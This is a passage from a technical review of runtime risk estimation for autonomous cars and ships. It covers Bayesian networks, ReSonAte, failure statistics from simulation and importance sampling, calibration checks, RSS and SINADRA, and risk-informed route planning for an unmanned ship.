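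Arshadizadeh and colleagues criticise conditional safety certificates for relying on yes-or-no conditions, but their monitor also classifies each image as either "familiar" or "unfamiliar" before the network receives it. The cut-off is a p-value of 0.01 in any of the three colour channels, which is as abrupt as the limits in the certificates. ReSonAte handles unfamiliar images better because it uses a gradual curve. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also evaluated their method's potential to improve safety, but not whether the calculation is fast enough for a moving vehicle.

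A hazard analysis can supply the structure of a Bayesian network. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and use a fault tree to trace its causes to conditions the car can measure. They divide these conditions into bands, such as light rain (below 0.25 centimetres an hour) and heavy rain (0.77 or more). During operation, the network uses the measured conditions to estimate the object detector's expected performance and the uncertainty of that estimate.

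The result describes confidence in one component, so turning it into an accident rate takes further steps. People also need to check the boundaries. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined theirs automatically from simulated drives, and two of the resulting rules contradict each other. In the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while the other permits speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy.

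Ships suit this approach because they have more time for the calculations. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) uses a Bayesian network to estimate the likelihood of consequences of different severity for each hazardous event. It combines these estimates into a single risk index that a path planner can calculate in real time for any point in the operating area. ReSonAte's collision rate counts a scrape and a sinking equally unless engineers add a severity for each consequence.

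Other work focuses on keeping the probabilities up to date. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, treats the probability of a catastrophic failure per mile as uncertain and lets it vary with road conditions. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a dynamic safety case that uses counts from operation to revise the failure probabilities of components, then propagates the revised values through the system's architecture to calculate a new operational risk. A bow-tie diagram could use the same kind of update to lower the rating of a barrier that fails more often than expected.

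Researchers do not agree that one large network is the right goal. Herd and colleagues argue that a network covering all the relevant dependencies in a vehicle is particularly difficult to build and maintain, and that industry neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for whole systems. They estimate the reliability of each component separately for each situation, and leave the rest to a safety case that combines numbers with qualitative arguments. This is more practical, and it avoids the risk that a mistake in one part of a large model distorts the rest. But data about each component alone cannot give the probability that two barriers fail together. Herd and colleagues evaluated their method on a single object detector and left combining several components to future work.

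## Where do the probabilities come from when accidents are rare?

ReSonAte multiplies the failure probabilities of barriers, so it requires a probability for every barrier in every condition that the car can report. Hartsell and colleagues got these probabilities by counting failures in a simulator, which works when failures are common. When they are rare, engineers have to steer the simulation towards dangerous scenes, ask experts, or learn from vehicles already in service.

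### Counting failures in simulation

To measure one barrier, Hartsell and colleagues simulated scenes in which only one threat could occur. For the learned driver's response to a vehicle in its lane, they removed pedestrians and put one slow or stopped vehicle in the car's path in each of 300 scenes. Weather and camera faults could vary. The barrier's failure rate is the share of scenes in which the driver did not slow down in time and the car reached the top event by approaching too fast. They used the same numbers for pedestrians because the driver seemed to recognise pedestrians and vehicles about equally well.

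Engineers describe the scenes in a scenario description language, using a short text file that lists what can vary and over which range. Software then draws a value from each range and produces the files that run the simulator. In the car's file, the town and route stayed fixed, while cloud, rain and standing water each took a random value from 0 to 100. Hartsell and colleagues wrote their own language because existing ones, such as Scenic, were made for cars, and they also needed scenes for their underwater vehicle. They ran 350 simulations of that vehicle with obstacles between half a metre and ten metres across.

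For a yes-or-no condition, such as a blurred camera, they turn counts into probabilities with Laplace's rule of succession. If the barrier failed in k of the n scenes with that condition, then

P(failure) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

With Laplace's rule, ten failures in 50 blurred scenes give a failure probability of 11/52, or 21%, compared with 20% for the plain count. The rule adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, which is the right correction if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand. The correction matters most when data are scarce. After five scenes without a failure, the plain count gives a failure probability of zero, while Laplace's rule gives 1/7.

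The monitor's score m for unfamiliar scenes is a continuous number, so there are no categories to count. Here Hartsell and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

P(failure | m) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(m − c)))

They chose a and c by maximum likelihood, meaning the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. The resulting curve, which ReSonAte uses for the learned driver, has a = 0.049 and c = 5.754, where c is the score at which success and failure are equally likely.

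### Combining several conditions

The learned driver depends on seven variables: whether each of three cameras is blurred, whether each is blocked, and the score m. The six yes-or-no variables alone have 64 combinations, so 300 scenes would give an average of fewer than five per combination. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of each variable separately and combine the results with Bayes' rule.

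Let p be the barrier's overall probability of success and pⱼ its probability of success when only condition sⱼ is known. If the conditions are independent of each other among the successful runs, then

P(success | s₁, …, sₙ) = [∏ⱼ pⱼ / pⁿ⁻¹] × [∏ⱼ P(sⱼ) / P(s₁, …, sₙ)]

The power of p is n − 1 because Bayes' rule puts one p in the denominator for each of the n variables, and the p in the numerator cancels one of them. The formula printed in the ReSonAte paper divides by p one time too few. Its product runs over m + 1 variables (m is a count here, not the monitor's score), but it divides by p to the power m − 1 instead of m. With a single variable the formula should return p₁, but the printed version returns p × p₁. This looks like a misprint. In their later study, Ramakrishna and colleagues combine the same seven variables and divide by 0.4 six times, which is correct if 0.4 is the overall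 probability of success.

Hartsell and colleagues also drop the second bracket, which is valid if the conditions are independent overall. The simplified formula can give impossible results. If two conditions each have a success probability of 0.9 and p is 0.5, it gives

0.9 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.62

The two independence assumptions contradict each other here. If both conditions are much more common in successful runs than in failed ones, they must occur together more often than they would by chance.

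To correct this, engineers can calculate the same expression for failure, 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.02, and divide the success value by the sum of the two. The probability of success is then 1.62/(1.62 + 0.02) = 0.988. The second bracket is the same for success and failure, so it cancels, and engineers no longer have to assume that the conditions are independent across all runs, only within the successful runs and within the failed ones.

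Three cameras in the same rain violate that assumption. Suppose the cameras are always all clear or all blurred, and the probability of success is 0.9 when they are clear, again with p = 0.5. For clear cameras, the repaired formula treats the three readings as independent evidence and gives a failure probability of 0.14%. The true figure is 10%, because the second and third cameras add no information. Using the number of blurred cameras as a single variable would avoid this error.

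### What a few hundred runs cannot show

Suppose a barrier never fails in 300 runs. If its true failure probability is f, the chance of no failures is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is 0.0099. At 95% confidence, the failure probability could therefore be almost 1 in 100. With Laplace's rule, the table would list 1/302, about a third of that, with no indication of how uncertain that estimate is.

Human drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A car that meets a stopped vehicle every ten miles and hits one in 100 of them would crash every 1,000 miles, more than 300 times as often, so a deployed car needs a far lower collision rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a car matches the human rate takes about a million miles without a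 crash. For fatal crashes, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) puts the required distance at hundreds of millions of kilometres, and a software change can require new evidence.

Rare failures also make estimates imprecise. With n random runs and a failure probability θ, the relative error is about 1/√(nθ), a standard result that *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) uses for power cuts. Since nθ is the expected number of failures, an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in a single time step between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, so even at the upper end, observing 100 crashes would take about 100 million steps.

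Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling was sufficient only because their prototypes crashed so often. For more refined systems they recommend guided sampling.

### Searching for dangerous scenes

Ramakrishna and colleagues built such a search for the CARLA car. They added constraints to the scenario language so that conditions change plausibly from one scene to the next. For example, rain can change by at most 5 points on the 100-point scale and the sun's angle by at most 10 degrees. They then wrote two search methods that use the results of earlier simulations.

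Random neighbourhood search draws a scene at random and simulates it. If the risk score exceeds a threshold, the method tries similar scenes. Once it has six close neighbours, it draws a new random scene.

Guided Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to all the scenes simulated so far. For any untried scene the model gives a predicted risk μ and an uncertainty σ, and the search picks the scene with the highest value of

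μ + √β σ

With β = 30, as in the experiment, a scene with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.02 scores 0.71, while one with μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1 scores 0.95. The search therefore tries the second scene, whose predicted risk is lower but more uncertain.

The three standard methods were random sampling, a grid, and the Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly. Each generated 250 scenes. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

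| Method | High-risk scenes | Clusters of scenes | Time (minutes) | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 2 | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 3 | 323 | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 2 | 315 | 34 |
| Random neighbourhood search | 83% | 6 | 332 | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian optimisation | 92% | 4 | 897 | 15 |

Bayesian optimisation had the highest share of high-risk scenes but found the fewest per hour, even though it started with results from the random sampler. Its model takes longer to update as scenes accumulate, which added more than two minutes per scene on average. Each simulation took little more than a minute, so this delay was significant, but it would hardly matter if each simulation took an hour. Random neighbourhood search is the better choice for this car, though its lead over the Halton sequence is small.

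The risk score is a weakness of the experiment because it adds ReSonAte's own estimate to the car's infractions, so the search favours scenes that the model already rates as dangerous. If slush can disable both barriers but the model does not include it, the search will find that danger only by luck. The 92% also does not show how often such scenes occur on the road.

### Correcting for a biased sample

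Importance sampling converts results from deliberately dangerous scenes into a realistic failure rate. If scene x has probability P(x) on the road and the simulator draws it with probability q(x), its result gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability is

(1/n) ∑ᵢ w(xᵢ)Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in heavy rain at dusk, and an engineer devotes 500 of 1,000 runs to those conditions. Each rainy run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 100 of the rainy runs fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or one failure in 5,000 encounters. Random sampling would need about 500,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

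A single failure among the ordinary runs would multiply this estimate by eleven, because it counts as much as 999 failures in the rain. The method is precise only if the simulator concentrates on the scenes that cause most failures, and weighting cannot account for a kind of failure that the simulator never draws. The study of power cuts therefore notes that engineers who use a learned sampling distribution have to certify how well it covers the rare events. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs. Engineers also need to know q(x), so the formula does not fit results from Bayesian optimisation, which calculates its next scene instead of drawing it at random.

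*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. The simulated drivers follow patterns from recorded traffic and occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle. At each critical moment, software identifies the vehicle posing the greatest danger to the car under test and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. If a cut-in normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and the simulator raises it to 1 in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

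In Part II, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town. They estimated three crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The same simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Some agreement is expected, because the method tunes the simulated drivers' mistakes to real crash statistics. The tests also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, which Autoware's developers then fixed. Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the software the true positions of all road users. The crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by perception failures, such as blurred camera images and missed pedestrians, which ReSonAte's tables are meant to cover.

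Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, included perception errors in their tests of a commercial truck's planning software. Another vehicle cut in, and they added noise to its perceived position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random runs. A search by reinforcement learning, which rewards likely noise that causes a collision, produced crashes in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model, which learns to generate dangerous noise, produced crashes in 3.1% of its runs, but these were more varied and came from much more plausible noise.

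Neither percentage is an accident rate, and Warner and colleagues do not convert them into one. They also based the noise on an assumed accuracy requirement instead of measuring it on real sensors. The searches are still useful for debugging. Warner and colleagues blame the planner for five of the diffusion model's nine collisions. In the other four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

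### Experts and vehicles in service

Where data are missing, experts can supply the numbers, as they do for the tables in some ship risk models. Their opinions can be added to the calculation as imaginary runs, as in Laplace's rule. Suppose an expert believes that a barrier fails once in 1,000 uses and trusts this belief as much as 1,000 test runs. After 300 real runs without a failure, the estimate is 1/1,300, less than a quarter of the 1/302 that Laplace's rule gives. The table should record that 1,000 of those 1,300 runs are opinion.

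Conservative Bayesian inference is more careful because experts state only the few beliefs they are prepared to defend, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with those beliefs. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes its use in "confidence bootstrapping", where an operator starts with a small fleet and expands it as long as no surprises occur.

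Large fleets now provide direct evidence of crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 12%. Waymo says its robotaxis had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

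The rates vary by place. In the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Engineers also cannot use fleet totals to determine how often a blurred camera makes the learned driver fail. An operator could estimate this from its logs, since barriers fail far more often than cars crash. Outsiders often cannot calculate even the crash rate, because only some operators publish their mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out.

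### Checking the estimates

A risk estimate is calibrated if events with a predicted probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. *CoSel* (2026) reports a calibration check, done in simulation, for a driving system that can use data from roadside sensors. Paths with a predicted risk of 35% led to contact with another road user 24% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 75% did so 57% of the time. Such overestimates would make a car too cautious. But 7.1% of paths with a predicted risk of zero led to contact when the car used only its own sensors, and 2.9% did when it added the roadside data. These underestimates are more dangerous, because a planner selects paths with low predicted risk.

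*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) reports tests of a simulated robot in a crowded corridor with deliberately miscalibrated uncertainty estimates. When the robot was overconfident about its own position and the pedestrians' movements, its average predicted risk was 0.09%, but it was in collision in 4.8% of time steps. Exaggerating only the uncertainty of the pedestrians' movements made the robot slow, but it reached its goal in 95% of runs. Exaggerating the uncertainty of its own position as well cut the success rate to 67%. Probability dilution caused this drop. A pedestrian who could be anywhere in a large area has only a small probability of being in any one spot, so the path ahead looks safe.

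The choice of score also matters, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes a bad estimate from none when events are rare. It is the average of (P − C)², where P is the predicted risk and C is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The overconfident robot scored 0.047, and a robot that always predicted zero risk would have scored 0.048. Log loss, the average of −ln(the probability given to what happened), separates estimates better. It was 1.04 for the overconfident robot and 0.13 for the slow, successful one.

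An operator can check the risk estimates on the road by adding up the predicted risks of all trips and comparing the total with the number of crashes. If the total is 10 and there are 20 crashes, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because if the predictions were correct, 20 or more crashes would happen only 0.35% of the time. At Waymo's crash rate, it takes about 8 million miles of driving to reach ten crashes. If a twentieth of crashes happen in heavy rain, it takes about 160 million miles to reach ten in heavy rain. Emergency braking interventions are more frequent than crashes, so they allow an earlier check on the learned driver.

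The car's reactions complicate this check. If it slows down whenever the predicted risk reaches 20% and then crashes in only 2% of those cases, the prediction may have been correct for the original speed. The operator therefore has to record the predicted risk of the action the car actually took.

### From the simulator to the road

Hartsell and colleagues simulated a blocked camera in their validation runs by blacking out 15% to 30% of the image. Mud on a real lens looks different, and both the detector and the learned driver may respond to it differently. The failure rate for a blurred camera also depends on the mix of scenes, because it is an average over the simulated weather. When rain is spread evenly from 0 to 100, half the scenes have rain above 50, so the average would probably be too high for a dry city.

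Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. A simulator can give false confidence if it is too easy or produce failures that never happen in reality if it is too harsh, and the failures it finds may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one kind of difference, such as differences in sensor data and driving behaviour, and even those measurements do not establish which differences change the result of a safety test. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation with real driving and two hybrid methods. Pure simulation underestimated real-world variability because its vehicle dynamics were idealised.

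Engineers can correct a simulator with a limited number of real tests. In *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), they run some scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. With F for a real result and G for a simulated one, the estimate is

average of (F − βG) over the paired runs + β × average of G over the other simulations

Suppose the learned driver fails in 13% of 200 real tests, in 9% of their simulated copies and in 10% of 10,000 further simulations. With β = 1, the estimate is 13% − 9% + 10% = 14%. The paired runs correct the simulator's bias, and the additional simulations reduce the random error. If the correlation between real and simulated results is ρ, the variance can fall to as little as 1 − ρ² of its original value, which is 19% for ρ = 0.9. In tests on autonomous driving and a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues needed markedly fewer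 real samples for the same precision.

The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare extremes to other tests. A few hundred real tests will almost never include a crash, so F would be zero every time, leaving nothing to correct. The same tests can include many late reactions by the learned driver to a dummy vehicle on a wet track. Engineers can therefore use them to check single entries in a table like ReSonAte's, but they have to take the probability that two good barriers fail together from fleet records or a cautious upper limit.

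## How can a system judge the risk of a move before making it?

ReSonAte estimates the collision rate for a car's current conditions. To choose between braking, changing lane and carrying on, the car also needs an estimate for the conditions each choice would create a few seconds later. Predicting its own movement is fairly easy, but it also has to predict the movements of everyone nearby, which is harder.

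Schneider and colleagues sort the existing methods by where in the decision they use the risk estimate. Some methods give the planner limits on movement before it plans a path. Others check a finished path and reject it if it is unsafe. A third group monitors for signs of danger and uses them to adjust the planner's safety margins.

### Time to collision

The simplest prediction is that everybody keeps the same speed. If a car at speed v follows a vehicle at a lower speed u, with a gap d between them, the time to collision is

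TTC = d/(v − u)

A car travelling at 50 km/h, 25 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h, will hit it in 4.5 seconds if neither changes speed. This measure, called time to collision, is popular because it needs only a distance and a difference in speed, and radar supplies both.

Time to collision fails when the vehicle ahead changes speed. If two vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, 15 metres apart, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. Then the vehicle ahead brakes at 7 m/s². Half a second later the time to collision is 4.0 seconds, but the car behind will hit the vehicle ahead in 1.6 seconds if it does nothing, because the vehicle ahead is still slowing down.

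### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules mentioned earlier, replaces constant speed with a worst case. The vehicle ahead may brake as hard as possible at any moment. The car behind may still be accelerating during its response time, and may then brake only as hard as its developers can guarantee. The safe following distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

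where ρ is the response time, a is the highest acceleration during that time, b is the guaranteed braking of the car behind and B is the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, with illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a and 8 m/s² for B. The car behind needs a gap of 11 metres if it can guarantee braking at 7 m/s², as on a dry road, but 23 metres if it can guarantee only 4 m/s², as on a wet one. The gap of 15 metres is therefore safe on the dry road and unsafe on the wet one, although the time to collision is infinite in both cases.

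CARLA's guide *RSS* describes how the simulator's built-in module applies the RSS rules. The module pairs the car with each relevant element of its surroundings, checks whether each pair is safe and calculates a response, which becomes restrictions on the car's controls.

The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. On a wet road, the vehicle ahead cannot brake at 8 m/s² either. If the software lowers B to 5 m/s², the safe distance falls from 23 metres to 16. Schneider and colleagues propose making this kind of adjustment during operation, so that the car reduces its safety margin only when its measurements support doing so.

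Schneider and colleagues object that time to collision and RSS ignore how road users interact. A driver ahead who is approaching a pedestrian at the kerb is much more likely to brake than one on an empty road. Yet if the distances and speeds are the same, both formulas give the same result in the two scenes, even with well-chosen parameters.

### Predicting what other drivers will do

Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment (SINADRA) uses a Bayesian network to model road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the interactions between road users as causes of behaviour. The Fraunhofer group's earlier method ignored these factors so that it would work everywhere. It rated how severe a collision would be and how easily the car could avoid it. *SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) also outlines a process for building and assuring the networks before deployment.

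Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the idea into open-source software with four steps:

1. It detects what class of situation the car is in.
2. A Bayesian network for that class estimates what the other road users intend to do.
3. The software turns these intentions into a distribution of possible trajectories.
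4. It rates the risk that the trajectories create for the car.

An invented example shows what the second step adds. The car is 15 metres behind another vehicle on a wet road, close enough that a hard stop ahead would cause a collision. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Suppose that such pedestrians step out within the next few seconds 10% of the time, that the driver ahead then brakes hard 40% of the time, and that drivers otherwise brake hard 0.1% of the time. The probability of a hard stop is

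0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.041

The probability of a collision is 0.001 on an empty road and about forty times as high when a pedestrian is present, even before any vehicle has changed speed. The car can therefore slow down immediately instead of waiting for brake lights ahead. On the empty road, it can keep a shorter gap than a worst-case rule permits, if its developers accept the remaining risk.

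Reich, Wellstein and colleagues demonstrated the software in CARLA with an example that estimates the risk that a vehicle in front will brake. The demonstration shows only that the steps can run together. The benefit on the road depends on whether the network's probabilities match the behaviour of real drivers. Simulated drivers brake according to programmed rules, so recorded traffic would be a better test. The Fraunhofer group has since developed a way to build the networks with machine learning and, in a logistics system, has linked the models that run on board to the hazard analysis behind them.

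Bayesian networks were already being used to judge the risk of a move in advance. The *Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a risk network from 2016 in which every variable had only two values. The survey identifies deciding what counts as unsafe as the main problem in evaluating an autonomous vehicle's risk. Researchers working on ships have since done the most to build that decision into the control system.

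### From hazard analysis to a ship's risk model

*Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) examines how a ship without a crew could manage its own risk. It cites a review of 64 models of ship collisions and groundings that found none directly suitable for autonomous ships. The paper proposes deriving a Bayesian network from STPA, a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands, and updating the network with measurements during the voyage.

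The goal has been called supervisory risk control. It belongs to the top layer of a ship's three-layer control system, which plans the mission and chooses between alternatives. The middle layer handles waypoints, and the lowest moves the rudder and propellers. On a ship with little autonomy, a human operator does the supervisory work, and control of risk can pass back and forth between the operator and the system during a voyage.

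The case study is an unmanned ship with a human supervisor on shore. The hazard is that the ship does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. One unsafe command is a route change that takes the ship too close to an obstacle, and the analysts found seven scenarios in which the guidance system might give this command. In one, the system misclassifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and predicts that it will give way.

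The network has the same structure as this chain of reasoning. The hazard is the final node, and the unsafe command is its parent. Each scenario adds a node for the function that has to work, such as predicting what an obstacle will do. The causes, such as poor visibility or an unreliable classifier, are the inputs. A measurement of fog then lowers confidence in the ship's classification of the obstacle, which lowers confidence in the predicted behaviour and raises the probability of an unsafe route.

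Analysts still have to decide which nodes to connect. A node with n yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of their 2ⁿ combinations, so an unsafe command with all seven scenarios as direct parents would need 128. Utne and colleagues reasoned that misclassifying an obstacle or misjudging its speed is dangerous only because it leads to a wrong prediction of what the obstacle will do. They therefore connected these two scenarios to the prediction instead of the command, which left the command with five parents and 32 combinations. Traffic density influences three scenarios, so one measurement of it changes several parts of the estimate.

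The probabilities still have to come from data or expert judgement. Some inputs change much faster than others, and engineers must decide which nodes the sensors can update during the voyage and how often.

*Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2022) connected such a network to a controller that weighs risk against operating costs. In the case study, the controller could change which engines were running, how the ship was controlled, and its speed.

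As an invented example, suppose running a second engine costs an extra €100 for one passage near rocks and cuts the probability of grounding after an engine failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If a grounding costs €2 million, the second engine prevents an average of €180 in losses, so it is worth running. In open water, where both probabilities might be ten times lower, it prevents only €18 in losses, so the ship should switch it off. A fixed rule to always or never run the second engine would either waste fuel in open water or leave the ship with too little protection near rocks.

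*Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (2023) presents a method for designing and verifying such controllers. In it, Johansen and colleagues combined the risk model with an electronic navigational chart. Johansen's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship*, compares the result to how a traditional ship's crew weighs safety and efficiency.

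Choosing a route requires risk estimates for thousands of places that the ship has not reached, whereas choosing a speed or an engine requires them for only a handful of options. In *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026), Kaya, Gezer and colleagues put a Bayesian network inside a route planner, which scored each route partly on the probability of hazardous events. Later that year, Gezer, Kaya, Utne and Skjetne added the severity of the consequences in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*.

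### What the ship's network takes into account

The 2026 network covers collisions and groundings, and its estimate for a point depends on the ship's heading and arrival time there.

Its inputs, the evidence nodes, have to be quantities that software can calculate for a place the ship has not yet reached. For grounding, they include the water depth, the distance to shore and whether the present heading leads aground within 150 metres. For collision, they include traffic density, the speed of the other vessel relative to the ship, and how close the two will come and when. If r is the position of the other vessel relative to the ship and w its relative velocity, the time and distance of closest approach are

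t = −(r · w)/|w|²  and  D = |r + tw|

Suppose another vessel is 240 metres ahead and 30 metres to one side, and the two approach each other on parallel courses at 3 m/s each. They will be closest in 40 seconds, when they are 30 metres apart. If several vessels are nearby, the network uses the one that will come closest.

The software sorts each of these numbers into bands. The distance of closest approach has five bands of 20 metres, and the top band also includes everything beyond 100 metres. Depth has five bands of 40 metres, so the network treats water 7 metres deep much like water 35 metres deep. To avoid shallow water, the system therefore relies mainly on the other grounding inputs and on a separate rule that excludes water less than 6 metres deep.

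The network resembles a bow-tie diagram. Its middle nodes act as preventive barriers because they estimate whether the ship could still avoid the accident by means other than the planner. Rescue resources are a barrier on the other side and reduce the accident's severity. Gezer and colleagues give each parent a weight for how strongly it pushes a node up or down, and each node a variance for how uncertain that influence is. A formula uses these values to generate the whole table, so nobody has to fill in large tables by hand.

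### One number for each point

For each hazardous event, the network returns a severity distribution, which gives a probability for each of five levels of harm. A planner cannot easily compare whole distributions, so each level gets a weight.

| Severity | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No accident, or contact without damage | 0 |
| Marginal | Cosmetic damage | 4 |
| Moderate | Damage to hull, propeller or rudder, minor injuries | 16 |
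| Critical | Hull breach, serious injuries, small fuel spill | 64 |
| Catastrophic | Loss of life, loss of the ship, large oil spill | 256 |

The risk index of an event is its average weight divided by the largest weight:

r = ∑ₛ pₛwₛ/256

Suppose a collision at some point on the route would have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 for moderate, critical and catastrophic consequences, and would otherwise be negligible. Then

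r = (0.1 × 16 + 0.05 × 64 + 0.02 × 256)/256 = 9.92/256 ≈ 0.039

The catastrophic outcome is the least likely of the three but contributes slightly more than half of the index.

The planner combines the events with the formula

R = 1 − ∏(1 − rₕ)

where rₕ is the index of event h. If grounding has an index of 0.10 at the same point, the combined index is 1 − 0.961 × 0.90 ≈ 0.135. This rule treats collision and grounding as independent, even though the network links them through shared causes such as the weather. For small values it matters little, because the result is close to the plain sum, here 0.139.

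The planner rejects any stretch of route on which the index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point. The example just passes, but it would fail if its grounding index were 0.12 instead of 0.10. Because the test uses the highest value, low values along a long safe section can't offset a high value in a short dangerous one.

A limit of 0.15 is hard to interpret, however. The planner would accept a 15% chance of a catastrophe, which gives 0.15, and moderate damage that was certain to happen, which gives 16/256, or about 0.06. If these were real probabilities, the risks would be absurd to accept. Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate the network with accident data, and they explain that its values are for comparing places, not for predicting accident rates. The limit therefore has no meaning outside this network, and anyone who recalibrated the probabilities would have to choose a new one.

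### Finding the route

Each straight stretch of route has a cost of

c = αℓ + (1 − α)βρ + γτ

Here ℓ is its length in metres, ρ is the average risk index multiplied by the length, and τ is a penalty for turning. With the study's weights (α = 0.1, β = 100 and γ = 0.6), each metre of straight route adds 0.1 + 90R to the total that the planner minimises, where R is the risk index. This is 4.6 where the index is 0.05 and 1.9 where it is 0.02, so the planner can choose a detour through safer water even if it is more than twice as long. Distance adds more to the total than risk does only where the index is below about 0.001.

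The turning penalty keeps the route from zigzagging between patches of slightly safer water. A 45-degree turn, the sharpest allowed, adds a penalty of 7.5, the same as 75 metres of risk-free travel.

The planner searches with a version of RRT*, an established method that grows a tree of possible routes from the ship's position:

1. It picks a random point in navigable water and takes a step of up to 50 metres towards it from the nearest point in the tree.
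2. It connects the new point to whichever point within 150 metres gives the cheapest route from the start, and skips any connection that exceeds the risk limit.
3. It checks whether nearby points could now be reached more cheaply through the new one, and reconnects them if so.

These steps repeat until the tree has reached its planned size and includes the destination. For every possible connection, the software calculates when the ship would arrive and estimates where the other vessels will be by then. At 3 m/s, for example, the ship reaches a point 600 metres along the route after 200 seconds. The same patch of water can therefore be acceptable on one route but forbidden on another that reaches it a minute later.

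The software checks at most three points on each connection. On a 150-metre connection, the points are 50 metres apart, so a narrow peak in risk can lie between them. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can therefore underestimate the highest risk. Closer sampling would help but would require more calculations.

### A simulated harbour entry

Gezer and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated approach to Kristiansund in Norway, through a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides. The ship had the dimensions of the *Gunnerus*, a 36-metre research vessel, and travelled at 3 m/s. The planner began a new search as soon as the previous one ended. The route moved over three successive plans as another vessel crossed the area.

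One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds. A new plan had to be ready within 16.7 seconds, the time the ship takes to cover one 50-metre step, which is enough time for roughly 88,000 risk calculations. As the search tree grows, each new node needs more calculations because it has more neighbours. The total grows with the square of the number of nodes, and it reached the deadline at about 1,640 nodes. The study's standard setting of 1,500 nodes should therefore take about 14 seconds. If a more detailed network took ten times as long per calculation, the limit would fall to about 520 nodes, and the routes would be rougher.

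These times suit a slow ship. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 230 metres in 16.7 seconds, so it would need a much smaller search or a simpler risk model.

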